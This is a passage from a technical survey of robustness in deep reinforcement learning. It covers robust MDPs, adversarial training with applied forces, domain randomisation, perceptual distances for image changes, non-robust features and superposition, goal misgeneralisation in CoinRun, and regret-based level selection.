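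How low the probability might be is a statistical question. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a short early version of their work, build the set from data using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D(f\,\|\,p)=\sum_j f_j\log\frac{f_j}{p_j}$$

Here f holds the observed frequencies and p the candidate probabilities. The set contains every p whose divergence from f is below a threshold. For the running robot, with f = (0.8, 0.2), a threshold of about 0.09 gives a set in which the probability of staying upright ranges from roughly 0.6 to 0.93. More data would justify a lower threshold and so a narrower range. Nilim and El Ghaoui show that robust planning with sets of this kind takes barely more computation than ordinary planning.

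The robust Bellman equation depends on an assumption called rectangularity. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) explains that under this assumption, the adversary's choice for one state and action doesn't limit its later choices. Friction often violates this. For example, a robot crossing two patches of the same floor might use 1 unit of energy on the first and 5 on the second if friction is low, or 4 and 2 if friction is high, for a total of 6 either way. A rectangular adversary can combine high friction on the first patch with low friction on the second, for a total of 9, even though no real floor in the example requires that much energy. The robust policy is then optimized for a case that cannot occur, and may be too cautious as a result.

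Nilim and El Ghaoui consider a related choice between an adversary who fixes the transition probabilities once and one who may change them at every step. The fixed version is often more realistic but seems hard to solve, so they solve the changing version, which gives an upper bound on the fixed version's worst-case cost. With discounting, the gap between the two costs shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows. However, their calculation still treats each state and action separately, so it would also allow the two patches to have different friction.

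Iyengar proves that under rectangularity, a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is sufficient. Zhang and colleagues' three-state example showed that this result can fail when the adversary tampers with observations. Iyengar's agent always knows its true state, even under worst-case transitions. But an agent with false observations may be unable to tell two states apart, and acting at random can then limit the damage.

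All this works for problems small enough to go through state by state, but nobody can write down a set of transition probabilities for every screen of a video game or posture of a robot. Deep reinforcement learning therefore approximates the set by changing the simulator during training, either with an opponent or at random.

### Training against an opponent that applies forces

Pinto and colleagues start from the observation that a wrong model of the world looks to the robot like an extra force. Suppose a robot of mass m turns out to weigh m + Δm. By Newton's second law,

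$$F=(m+\Delta m)\,a\quad\Longrightarrow\quad ma=F-\Delta m\,a$$

so the heavier robot moves as the original robot would with an additional force of Δm·a holding it back. An extra kilogram, accelerated at 2 metres per second squared, acts like a drag of 2 newtons, plus about 10 newtons of additional weight. Greater friction likewise acts like a force at the foot against the direction of motion. A policy that copes with every such force should therefore also cope with changes in mass and friction.

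In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), a second network, the adversary, receives the same state as the agent and applies forces to chosen parts of the simulated body, up to a fixed maximum. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, and training alternates between the two. ATLA later used this scheme for false sensor readings. Pinto and colleagues let the adversary keep learning because an agent that trains against a fixed opponent may adapt to little beyond that opponent's behavior.

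The adversary can adapt its forces to the situation. In the inverted pendulum task, a cart has to keep a pole upright. When the cart is still and the pole leans, the adversary pushes the pole further over. When the cart is moving fast and the pole is vertical, the adversary pushes in the direction of travel, so the cart has to speed up even more or let the pole fall. Pushing backwards would do less harm because the cart could slow down. Against Hopper, a one-legged robot, the adversary holds the foot back in the air and reduces the foot's grip on the ground.

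The adversary's maximum force corresponds to α in the formula for conditional value at risk. With a maximum of zero, RARL is standard training, and a stronger adversary makes the agent concentrate on worse cases. But this correspondence is informal. Hopper's adversary pushes on the foot, while the tests for changed mass alter the torso, so the forces in training don't exactly reproduce the changes at test time. The evidence that training against these forces helps with those changes is experimental. Pinto and colleagues report that RARL coped better than standard training with most of the changes in mass and friction they tried. The argument doesn't extend to changes that forces on the robot can't reproduce, such as a brighter camera image.

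### Why the opponent can spoil training

Pinto and colleagues themselves warned that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the agent from doing the task. Part of the problem is that the largest disturbance is almost always the adversary's best choice, as *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out. That paper adds a cooperative part to the adversary's reward, which favours the smallest disturbance that still makes the agent fail.

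The adversary may also learn faster than the agent, as Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, note. They change what the adversary tries to maximise. Instead of the agent's total cost, it maximises the cost relative to the size of its own disturbances w:

$$J=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\|w_t\|_2^2\right]}$$

Doubling every force quadruples the denominator of this ratio, so the adversary gains only if the agent's cost more than quadruples. This favors well-timed pushes over hard ones. Only the step size changes in the agent's own update. The ratio resembles one used in H∞ control, the branch of control theory behind RARL, but Lee and Lee stress that their method doesn't have that theory's guarantees. The method helped most on a double pendulum, where a fall ends the episode, and less on an easier single pendulum.

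Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, found that a simulated walker spends much of its time during RARL with its torso low and its speed near zero. It learns little about walking from these states, however hard the adversary pushes it. Their method, RACER, adds a risk term for postures close to a fall and lowers the adversary's reward when this term is high, so that the adversary weakens its attacks when the agent is close to falling. When they instead strengthened attacks in risky states, training became much less stable.

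RACER also addresses a problem with value estimates. Many current algorithms train two critics and use the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overestimate. If the critics estimate 10 and 9, using 9 does little harm. If adversarial pushes drive the estimates apart to 14 and 4, the algorithm uses 4, although their average is 9. Over many updates, this makes the agent undervalue good actions. RACER therefore adds a penalty for the squared difference between the two estimates.

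It is less certain how much these repairs achieve. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work that found RARL unstable even for simple linear systems with quadratic costs, so the instability isn't limited to large networks. But in their own final tests against newly trained adversaries, plain RARL had a higher average score on all four tasks than two later methods meant to improve it. RACER did better than all three, but each method had only five training runs and results varied widely between runs, so some of the gaps could easily be due to chance.

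### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation needs no opponent. Before each training episode, the simulator draws physical parameters such as mass and friction at random from ranges the engineer has chosen. The policy then learns from many slightly different worlds, and its training maximises the average return over them:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal D}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\right]\right]$$

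where 𝒟 is the distribution from which the simulator draws its settings. This avoids the contest between two learners, but as Lee and Lee observe, the result depends on the ranges. If training covers friction coefficients from 0.5 to 1.5, it may give no help on ice with a coefficient of 0.1. Much wider ranges can include worlds in which the task is nearly impossible.

Random draws also rarely produce the worst combinations. Suppose the simulator varies ten parameters independently, and the robot is in serious danger only when all ten lie in the worst tenth of their ranges. The chance of this in any episode is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, so the agent will almost certainly never train on it. An adversary can search for such a combination. Methods such as EPOpt combine the two approaches by drawing the parameters at random and then training on the episodes with the lowest returns.

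Pinto and colleagues object that nobody can list every way in which a simulator differs from the real world. Their adversary removes the need for such a list, but the designer still has to decide where it may push and how hard, and a poor decision has much the same effect as a poor choice of parameter ranges.

Domain randomisation also blurs what counts as a shift. If an agent has trained on friction from 0.5 to 1.5, a test at 0.7 is within its training range, even if it never encountered that exact value. Altmann and colleagues similarly object that training on huge numbers of generated levels makes it hard to create a distinct test. They instead remove information from the observation, for example by showing the agent only the cells around it, so that it has less of the layout to memorise.

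### The size of a brighter screen

A brighter screen is an observation shift, so one might expect methods such as SA-DQN to cover it. But the perturbation budget is far too small. Take one 84 × 84 frame, which has 7,056 pixels, and make each pixel 10 of 255 levels brighter, assuming that none is close enough to white to hit the maximum. Then

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\frac{10}{255}\approx0.039\qquad\qquad\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{7056}\times\frac{10}{255}=\frac{840}{255}\approx3.29$$

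The usual Atari budget allows at most 1/255 per pixel, and hence an ℓ2 size of at most 84/255, or about 0.33. The brighter frame exceeds both limits tenfold. (For a stack of four frames the ℓ2 figures double, but their ratio stays the same.)

Movement produces even larger changes by these measures. If a white bar ten pixels tall moves one pixel sideways on a black background, only ten pixels turn white and ten turn black, but each changes by its full range.

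| Change to one frame | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|
| Anything within a budget of 1/255 | at most 0.004 | at most 0.33 |
| Every pixel 10 levels brighter | 0.039 | 3.29 |
| Ten-pixel white bar moved by one pixel | 1 | 4.47 |

A certificate at 1/255 therefore has nothing to say about either change.

Raising the budget does little to solve this. A budget of 10/255 would include the brighter frame, but also every other pattern of changes up to 10 levels, including patterns designed to do far more damage. Including the moving bar would require a budget of 1, which would let an adversary replace the whole picture with any other.

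Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, studies natural changes, which are image changes chosen without knowledge of the policy. To change the brightness and contrast, each pixel s(i,j) becomes

$$\hat s(i,j)=\alpha\,s(i,j)+\beta$$

In the game JamesBond, α is 0.9 and β is 20. On a scale from 0 to 255, a grey pixel of 100 becomes 110 and a black one becomes 20, so even this mild setting exceeds the budget by a factor of up to 20. Korkmaz also shifts the image by one or two pixels, rotates it by a few degrees and blurs it. Atari agents can lose most of their score under such changes.

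Under the paper's formal definition, an attack ξ(s,π) may depend on the policy π as well as the frame, while a natural change ξ(s) must be the same for every policy under study. The settings for natural changes still differ from game to game. If an experimenter chooses them by testing which ones reduce performance, the choice depends partly on the agent.

### Perceptual distance

A person may barely notice a picture that has moved by one pixel, although it is a huge change by the ℓ∞ norm. Korkmaz therefore measures changes with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares how an image-recognition network responds to the two pictures. The calculation runs as follows:

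1. The network processes both images, and the program records its activations at several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, the program normalises the activations and multiplies each channel by a fixed weight.
3. It takes the squared difference between the two images at each position, averages over positions and adds up the layers.

As a formula, this is

$$d(s,\hat s)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\|w_l\odot\left(y^l_{hw}(s)-y^l_{hw}(\hat s)\right)\right\|_2^2$$

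where y^l_{hw} is the vector of normalised activations in layer l at position (h,w), H_l and W_l are the height and width of the layer, and w_l holds the channel weights. Identical images have a distance of 0. Korkmaz's measurements compare natural changes with the Carlini–Wagner attack:

| Game | Carlini–Wagner attack | Brightness and contrast | Shift of one or two pixels | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
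| BankHeist | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| JamesBond | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Pong | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Riverraid | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| TimePilot | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Measured by LPIPS, images with changed brightness or small shifts are closer to the original than attacked images are in all five games. Blurred images are further from the original than attacked ones in BankHeist and TimePilot. Korkmaz treats LPIPS as a good approximation of human perception and concludes that natural changes can do as much harm as an attack while being harder to see.

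That conclusion relies heavily on LPIPS. Its developers fitted it to people's judgements of altered photographs, and an Atari frame, with its flat blocks of colour and a ball a few pixels wide, looks very different from a photograph. Some of the results are hard to believe as measures of what a player would notice. The brightness setting for Pong (α = 1.7, β = 40) turns a grey of 100 into 210, yet the resulting LPIPS distance is about a third of that for an attack built to be as small as possible. In Riverraid, the setting turns every pixel darker than about 115 black. A player would surely notice both changes. The normalisation in step 2 may be partly responsible, since it discounts changes that make all the activations at a position stronger or weaker together.

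Averaging over positions causes a different problem. Erasing the ball from a frame of Pong would leave most of the picture the same, so the distance could be tiny, but the player would have lost the object that matters most for the next move.

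## Robustness in the features a policy uses

A good Pong player uses the ball to decide where to move, but a trained agent may be using something else. It could follow the opponent's paddle, which moves with the ball, or a faint pattern that no person would notice, and still win every game in training. Papers on feature robustness have at least three different requirements in mind:

- The agent should not react to pixels that are irrelevant to the task. If the digits of the score change colour, its action should stay the same. Experimenters can check this by altering one pixel at a time and mapping how strongly the network responds, but someone has to decide which pixels are irrelevant.
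- The agent should use features that still point to the right action after a small perturbation.
- The agent should use features that still indicate reward when the environment changes, for example when the goal moves.

An agent can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, it may not use the score display but still infer the ball's position from a pattern so faint that a change of 1/255 per pixel reverses it. An agent that follows a large, clear landmark can withstand such changes but still go to the wrong place when the goal is no longer beside the landmark.

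### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the requirement about small perturbations a mathematical form. They consider images x with a label y that is +1 or −1, for cat and dog, say. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the animal looks, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is ρ-useful, for a positive ρ, if it goes with the label on average:

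$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]\ge\rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for a positive γ, if this remains true when an adversary picks the worst perturbation δ from an allowed set Δ(x) for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma$$

A useful feature is non-robust if the worst-case average falls below zero. The feature then counts, on average, as evidence for the wrong class.

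For a linear feature, f(x) = Σwᵢxᵢ, the worst case follows the same sum as the FGSM attack on Pong, so a usefulness of ρ drops to ρ − ε·Σ|wᵢ|. With a budget ε of 1/255, a feature with a usefulness of 0.6 that puts a weight of 0.2 on each of 100 pixels drops to 0.6 − 20/255, or about 0.52. An equally useful feature that puts a weight of 0.02 on each of 10,000 pixels drops to 0.6 − 200/255, or about −0.18. Ordinary training doesn't favor the concentrated feature, because both are equally useful on clean images.

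### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues then asked whether non-robust features carry real information or are accidents of a particular training set. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a standard classifier.
2. For each training image they chose a new target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every dog, say, to "cat".
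3. They perturbed the image slightly until the classifier put it in the target class, and relabelled it accordingly.
4. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

The new training set looks completely mislabelled to a person, with clear pictures of dogs marked "cat". The new classifier still got 63.3% of the ordinary test images right when the targets were random and 43.7% when they followed the fixed rule. Guessing would give 10%, and a classifier trained on the original data scored 95.3%.

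A little information from visible features may leak into the version with random targets, because the perturbation can slightly strengthen those features. Leakage can't explain the result under the fixed rule, because a classifier that learned from visible shapes under that rule would call every dog a cat and do worse than guessing on the real test.

In a reverse experiment, the group built a training set that preserved mainly the features used by an adversarially trained classifier. Standard training on that set, without an adversary, produced a fairly robust classifier. This suggests that vulnerability depends on the features in the training data as well as on the training method.

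The theory does not cover every attack. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention adversarial examples that exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features in the theory are as useful as ordinary image features. If they were, it argues, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them, not just do well on the classification task that produced them.

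### From labels to actions

A frame of Pong has no label. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, points out that reinforcement learning has no ground truth for the correct action. The nearest substitute is the difference in value between two actions, D(s) = Q(s, up) − Q(s, down). One could then call a feature useful for this choice if

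$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\left[D(s)\cdot f(s)\right]\ge\rho$$

and robustly useful if the average stays positive when an adversary perturbs the frame that f receives. Because D is large where the choice matters and near zero where it doesn't, the formula rightly gives most weight to the critical frames.

Even so, the translation from image classifiers to policies loses a lot. D has to come from a network's estimates, which may be wrong, whereas a photograph's label is known in advance. The photographs also stay the same for every classifier, but in a game the average is taken over the states that the policy π visits. A policy that uses other features reaches other states, which changes the usefulness of every feature. An attack also moves the agent to new states. Finally, the same feature may call for "up" in one situation and "down" in another, so its average can be zero even though the agent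 needs it.

Korkmaz therefore defines sensitivity by the return. A direction in pixel space is a high-sensitivity direction if shifting every observation a little way along it greatly reduces the return, while an equally long shift in a random direction does not. To find such directions, Korkmaz computed a small perturbation for one random frame and added it to every frame of another episode. Korkmaz then measured the impact, which is the share of the agent's score lost, from 0 for no loss to 1 for a fall to the game's minimum. Over six Atari games the impact ranged from 0.52 in TimePilot to 1.0 in Pong, while random noise of the same length never exceeded 0.08. These figures come from an attack that favours sparse changes. The impact of directions from the Carlini–Wagner attack varied much more between games and was only 0.02 in JamesBond.

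In CrazyClimber, 71% of the changed actions became the same action. Korkmaz takes such patterns as evidence that the direction is a non-robust feature that the agent uses to choose that action. But a blind spot in the weights could also push many frames towards one action. The study did not test whether a new agent could learn to play from the faint pattern alone, which would be the counterpart to the relabelling experiment. Some directions carried over to other games and to agents trained with the SA-DQN penalty, so they are not quirks of a single network. But a pattern that does harm in games with different pictures and rules may reflect something the networks have in common, and need not contain information about good moves.

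### Why such features exist

Recent explanations look inside the network. A layer often has to represent more features than it has dimensions. Some image classifiers, for example, distinguish 1,000 classes using a layer of 512 numbers. They manage this by giving the features directions that overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. The price is interference, which Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write as

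$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

where h is the layer's activity, aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction. The left side is what the network reads off for feature j. On ordinary images few features are active at once, so the sum stays small. An adversary can activate many together. If 50 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, raising every one of them by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for j, although j itself has not changed.

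Stevinson and colleagues tested this on a synthetic task in which they could calculate the best attack. The perturbations PGD found matched it closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random perturbations score 0. The share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. On this account, the weakness can come from how the network compresses its features, even if each feature is sensible. Stevinson and colleagues regard superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability, and as an addition to Ilyas and colleagues' account.

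Adversarially trained networks appear to pack fewer features into the same number of dimensions. Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), found about twice as much interference between features in non-robust models as in robust ones. Elimadi, in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), investigated why with a toy network that compresses 100 input features into 20 dimensions and reconstructs them. Elimadi made 30 of the features strong and 70 faint, using the faint ones to represent non-robust features. The adversarially trained network dropped all 70 faint features and kept the 30 strong ones in every setting, including two in which a network with standard training kept all 100.

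The experiment's design makes this result likely. By a rough calculation, the attack was about 1 in size, while a faint feature never exceeded 0.2, so the attack could overwhelm any of them. The network also dropped features because they were faint, and it would have kept a strong feature even if that feature predicted poorly in other settings. None of these studies tested a policy, so applying their results to game agents and robots is still conjecture.

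### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that rely on a strong but unreliable feature. CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which ends the level. The researchers trained an agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. At test time, they put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach.

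The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. The coin often lies in its path, so its score alone would understate the problem. In a later study of the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. The standard agent's small advantage may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. A modified agent first recorded images from 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward there, and then collected 71.70% of coins, which shows that more coins were within reach.

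Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned to head for the end wall or simply to move right. When they made the wall permeable, the agent passed through it in all 114 cases in which it got that far, which suggests it had learned to move right. PPO also trains a critic to estimate future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic had thus learned different spurious cues in the same training run.

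They call this failure goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its skills but pursues something other than the reward. To distinguish it from incompetence, they compare two explanations of the agent's path, one in which it seeks some goal and one in which it merely reacts to what is in front of it. By this comparison, a gridworld path to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a route and wandered when it started elsewhere.

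A more varied training set helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and found that coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level were enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

The right generalisation isn't always clear. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That is a mistake only if the designer cared about shape, and the agent could not have learned that from the training levels.

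A test with small perturbations may not reveal any of this. Suppose the CoinRun agent is attacked on its training levels with changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. If it keeps moving right, it still reaches the coin every time and gets a perfect score. Its action could even be certified as robust in every frame. On a level where the coin has been moved and the agent runs past it, such certificates would show that the agent still runs past the coin under any perturbation that small.

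### Two imagined agents

Two hypothetical CoinRun agents show how the requirements differ. The wall-follower heads for the end wall, which is large and easy to see. The texture-reader heads for the coin wherever it is, but recognises it only by a faint pattern in its shading. A change of 1/255 per pixel can erase this pattern or copy it onto a rock.

| Requirement | Wall-follower | Texture-reader |
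|---|---|---|
| Ignores irrelevant pixels | Depends on whether the wall counts as relevant | Yes |
| Cue survives small perturbations | Yes | No |
| Cue still indicates reward when the coin moves | No | Yes |

The wall shows why relevance is hard to define. In the training levels it reliably indicates where the coin is, so an experimenter who looked only at those levels might well class it as relevant. By the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, with the training levels as the distribution, the wall is a robustly useful feature and the coin's texture is a non-robust one. Yet the policy that relies on the texture, not the wall, has identified the right object.

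Neither agent has feature robustness, because each relies on a cue that one kind of change makes useless. The texture-reader still works in a new layout, but a slight blur might remove the pattern it needs.

### Rewriting experience to break a spurious cue

The wall-follower goes wrong because the wall and the coin always appear together in training. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem for a self-driving car. Traffic is heavy by day and sparse at night, so the car may learn to judge traffic by brightness and then fail when a special event fills the roads after dark. Brightness and traffic vary together because both depend on something the car can't observe, such as the time of day and people's habits, not because brightness causes traffic.

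Adding small noise to the car's observations won't produce a crowded road at night, because that situation is too far from anything in the data. Ding and colleagues construct decision problems in which a policy trained against a uniform set of changed dynamics earns a lower return than one trained against changes in the hidden cause. They prove that the gap is at least an eighth of the maximum return, however large the uniform set, but they don't show how common such problems are.

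Their algorithm, RSC-SAC, makes up the missing situations from recorded ones:

1. It takes a batch of recorded steps and selects a share of them to rewrite.
2. In each selected state it picks one variable i at random, such as brightness.
3. It replaces that variable's value with the one from another recorded state, k, which should differ as much as possible in variable i and as little as possible in everything else.
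4. A learned model predicts the reward and next state that would follow, and the agent trains on a mixture of real and rewritten steps.

The rule for choosing k is

$$k=\arg\max_k\frac{\|s^i-s^i_k\|^2}{\sum_{j\ne i}\|s^j-s^j_k\|^2}$$

In a made-up example, the current state has brightness 1.0 and traffic 0.8. A night scene with brightness 0.1 and traffic 0.3 scores 0.81/0.25 = 3.2. A dusk scene with brightness 0.4 and traffic 0.7 scores 0.36/0.01 = 36, so the algorithm chooses the dusk scene. The rewritten state has brightness 0.4 and traffic 0.8, which represents a dark road with more traffic than either the night or the dusk scene.

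Ding and colleagues built eight tasks with spurious correlations, four in a driving simulator and four with a robot arm. They compared RSC-SAC with other methods, including ATLA and soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm that RSC-SAC builds on. The scores come from environments where the correlation no longer held, and a score of 1 equals SAC's score in the original environment.

| Task | SAC | ATLA | RSC-SAC |
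|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness (driving) | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| Behavior (driving) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| Crossing (driving) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 1.04 |
| CarType (driving) | 0.63 | 0.52 | 1.03 |
| Lift (arm) | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Stack (arm) | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Wipe (arm) | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Door (arm) | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

ATLA, which trains against false sensor readings, gave no consistent protection. It did worse than SAC on four tasks and better on four, and many of these differences are small compared with the spread in the results. RSC-SAC did not protect against every kind of disturbance either. When Ding and colleagues added strong random noise to the Lift task, RSC-SAC scored 0.44, about the same as SAC's 0.46.

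They also tried a simpler fix, a penalty that makes the agent use fewer inputs. This helped when the misleading variable was irrelevant to the task, since the agent could then ignore it, but failed when both correlated variables mattered, as with the positions of a door and its handle.

The group concedes that swapping variables can break real causes along with spurious correlations, and performance collapsed when more than about 80% of the data was rewritten. They tested the method only on states described by a few numbers. In an image, no single entry stands for "traffic", so swapping pixels would not have the same effect. They also designed the tasks themselves, around the kind of failure that the method repairs. Chen and colleagues, who include the method in their library, found across 273 test conditions that the shift a method is meant to address does not reliably predict where the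 method does well.

### Choosing training levels by regret

If a simulator can generate levels in which the wall and coin are apart, an adversary can look for them. It should not simply pick the levels with the lowest return, because it would then favour levels that nobody can solve. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use an adversary that maximises regret, the gap between the best achievable return in a level θ and the agent's own:

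$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

In an impossible level, the best possible return and the agent's return are both 0, so the regret is 0. If the best policy would get a return of 0.9 and the agent gets 0.1 because it ran past the goal, the regret is 0.8, and the adversary will choose that level again. The agent learns to minimise its largest regret.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about "distinguishing" levels, in which pursuing the spurious goal can reduce the true reward. If such levels make up 1% of training and returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues only the spurious goal loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may therefore settle on that policy, which can fail badly once distinguishing levels become common.

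Minimising the largest regret closes this gap. An ideal policy that can see which level it is in has zero regret on every level. If a policy's largest regret is at most 0.01, its return is at most 0.01 below that ideal on every level, and so on every mixture of levels. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can generate, and it depends on the reward being correct in all of them.

The experiments used three custom-built maze games. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in the top left corner. The experiments varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10% and compared domain randomisation with two methods that seek out levels with high regret. Prioritised level replay keeps the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the policy on them again. ACCEL also edits those levels to create similar ones.

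With domain randomisation, the mouse kept running to the corner unless at least about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods were reliable at 1%, and some at lower shares. In a second maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, even domain randomisation needed the cheese to be elsewhere in only about 1% of levels. When no such levels appeared, the adversary had none to replay, and ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them.

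This kind of adversary would train a policy out of relying on following walls, but not out of recognizing the coin by its texture. It moves walls and goals without changing the coin's shading, and an agent that finds the coin in every layout has no regret for the adversary to exploit.

Estimating regret is the main practical difficulty, since nobody normally knows the best possible return for a level. The usual estimate substitutes the highest return the agent has achieved there. This worked badly in the third maze, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. The training levels had many chests and few keys, and the distinguishing levels had the reverse. An agent that hoards keys rarely scores well in a level with few chests, so its best past score and the estimated regret are both low, and the adversary passes over the levels the agent needs. ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in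 this maze. When the researchers calculated the best return exactly, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every share above zero that they tested.

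## Whether one kind of robustness implies another

SA-DQN trains against altered pixels, RARL against pushes on a robot's body, and the regret-based methods against rearranged mazes. All of them look for a policy that does well under the worst change an adversary can make. This similarity does not establish that they aim at a single property, or that a policy trained against faint input perturbations will also become more robust to pushes or rearranged mazes.

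### The argument for a single property

Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Every kind of robustness is good performance in the worst case over some set of changes.
2. Small input perturbations are one such set.
3. A policy that is smooth on this set, so that its output barely changes when the input does, should also be smooth a little further out.

If all three hold, training against small perturbations should give some protection against brighter screens, slippery floors and moved coins.

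Premise 1 is true of small-perturbation robustness by definition, and of shift robustness if we care about the worst environment rather than the average one. Feature robustness fits the premise less easily because it concerns what a policy relies on. We can restate it as good performance in every environment where the spurious cues no longer coincide with the reward. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) takes roughly this approach, treating robustness as invariance across environments that differ by interventions, such as moving the coin while leaving the wall in place. Features that cause the right answer still predict it after an intervention, but shortcuts may not.

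The same paper cites a 2024 result by Richens and Everitt that agents robust across environments must implicitly learn a causal model of the world. Shift robustness therefore implies something close to feature robustness, but only when the range of environments is wide. If the levels differ only in where the obstacles are, an agent can handle them all by following the wall, without learning such a model.

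Premise 2 is true but doesn't help much, because robustness over one set of changes guarantees robustness over another only if the first set contains the second. The usual perturbation budget for Atari doesn't include brightening the screen, and a slippery floor isn't an input perturbation.

The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3. Suppose that in some frame "down" leads "stay" by 0.40, and that changing every pixel by one brightness level can reduce the lead by at most 0.05. If the same limit holds for each further level, the lead survives any perturbation of up to seven levels, but the brighter screen differs by ten. Training also enforced the limit only within one level of the frame, so the network's output may change much faster beyond that. SA-DQN lost nearly every point in Pong when perturbations were five times as large as those it was trained against. Image classifiers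 behave similarly. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that a digit classifier trained against perturbations of 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4.

Inferring robustness to one disturbance from robustness to another is no safer. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares benchmark results for a PPO agent on HalfCheetah with random noise added to either its observations or its actions. Observation noise reduced performance substantially at both levels tested. Action noise caused a smaller drop at both levels, but the drop grew more steeply from the lower level to the higher one.

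### From perturbed inputs to perturbed distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation repairs premise 2 by making the set of changes much larger. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, protect a model against every data distribution close to the one that produced its training data:

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_P\left[\ell(\theta;Z)\right]$$

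Here P₀ is the original distribution and ℓ is the loss of a model with weights θ on an example Z. W_c is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest average of c(z,z₀) over all ways of turning one distribution into the other by moving examples from z₀ to z. The function c(z,z₀) is usually the squared distance between z and z₀.

Because ρ limits only the average cost, the adversary can move some examples further than others. With ρ = 0.01, it can move every example by 0.1, or one example in a hundred by 1. The set therefore includes both ordinary attacks, in which every input moves a little, and real shifts in the data. A model that does well on the whole set has both kinds of robustness up to that size, which is the strongest argument for treating them as one property.

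Nobody can solve this problem directly for a deep network. Sinha and colleagues replace the limit ρ with a price γ per unit of cost, and train on the loss

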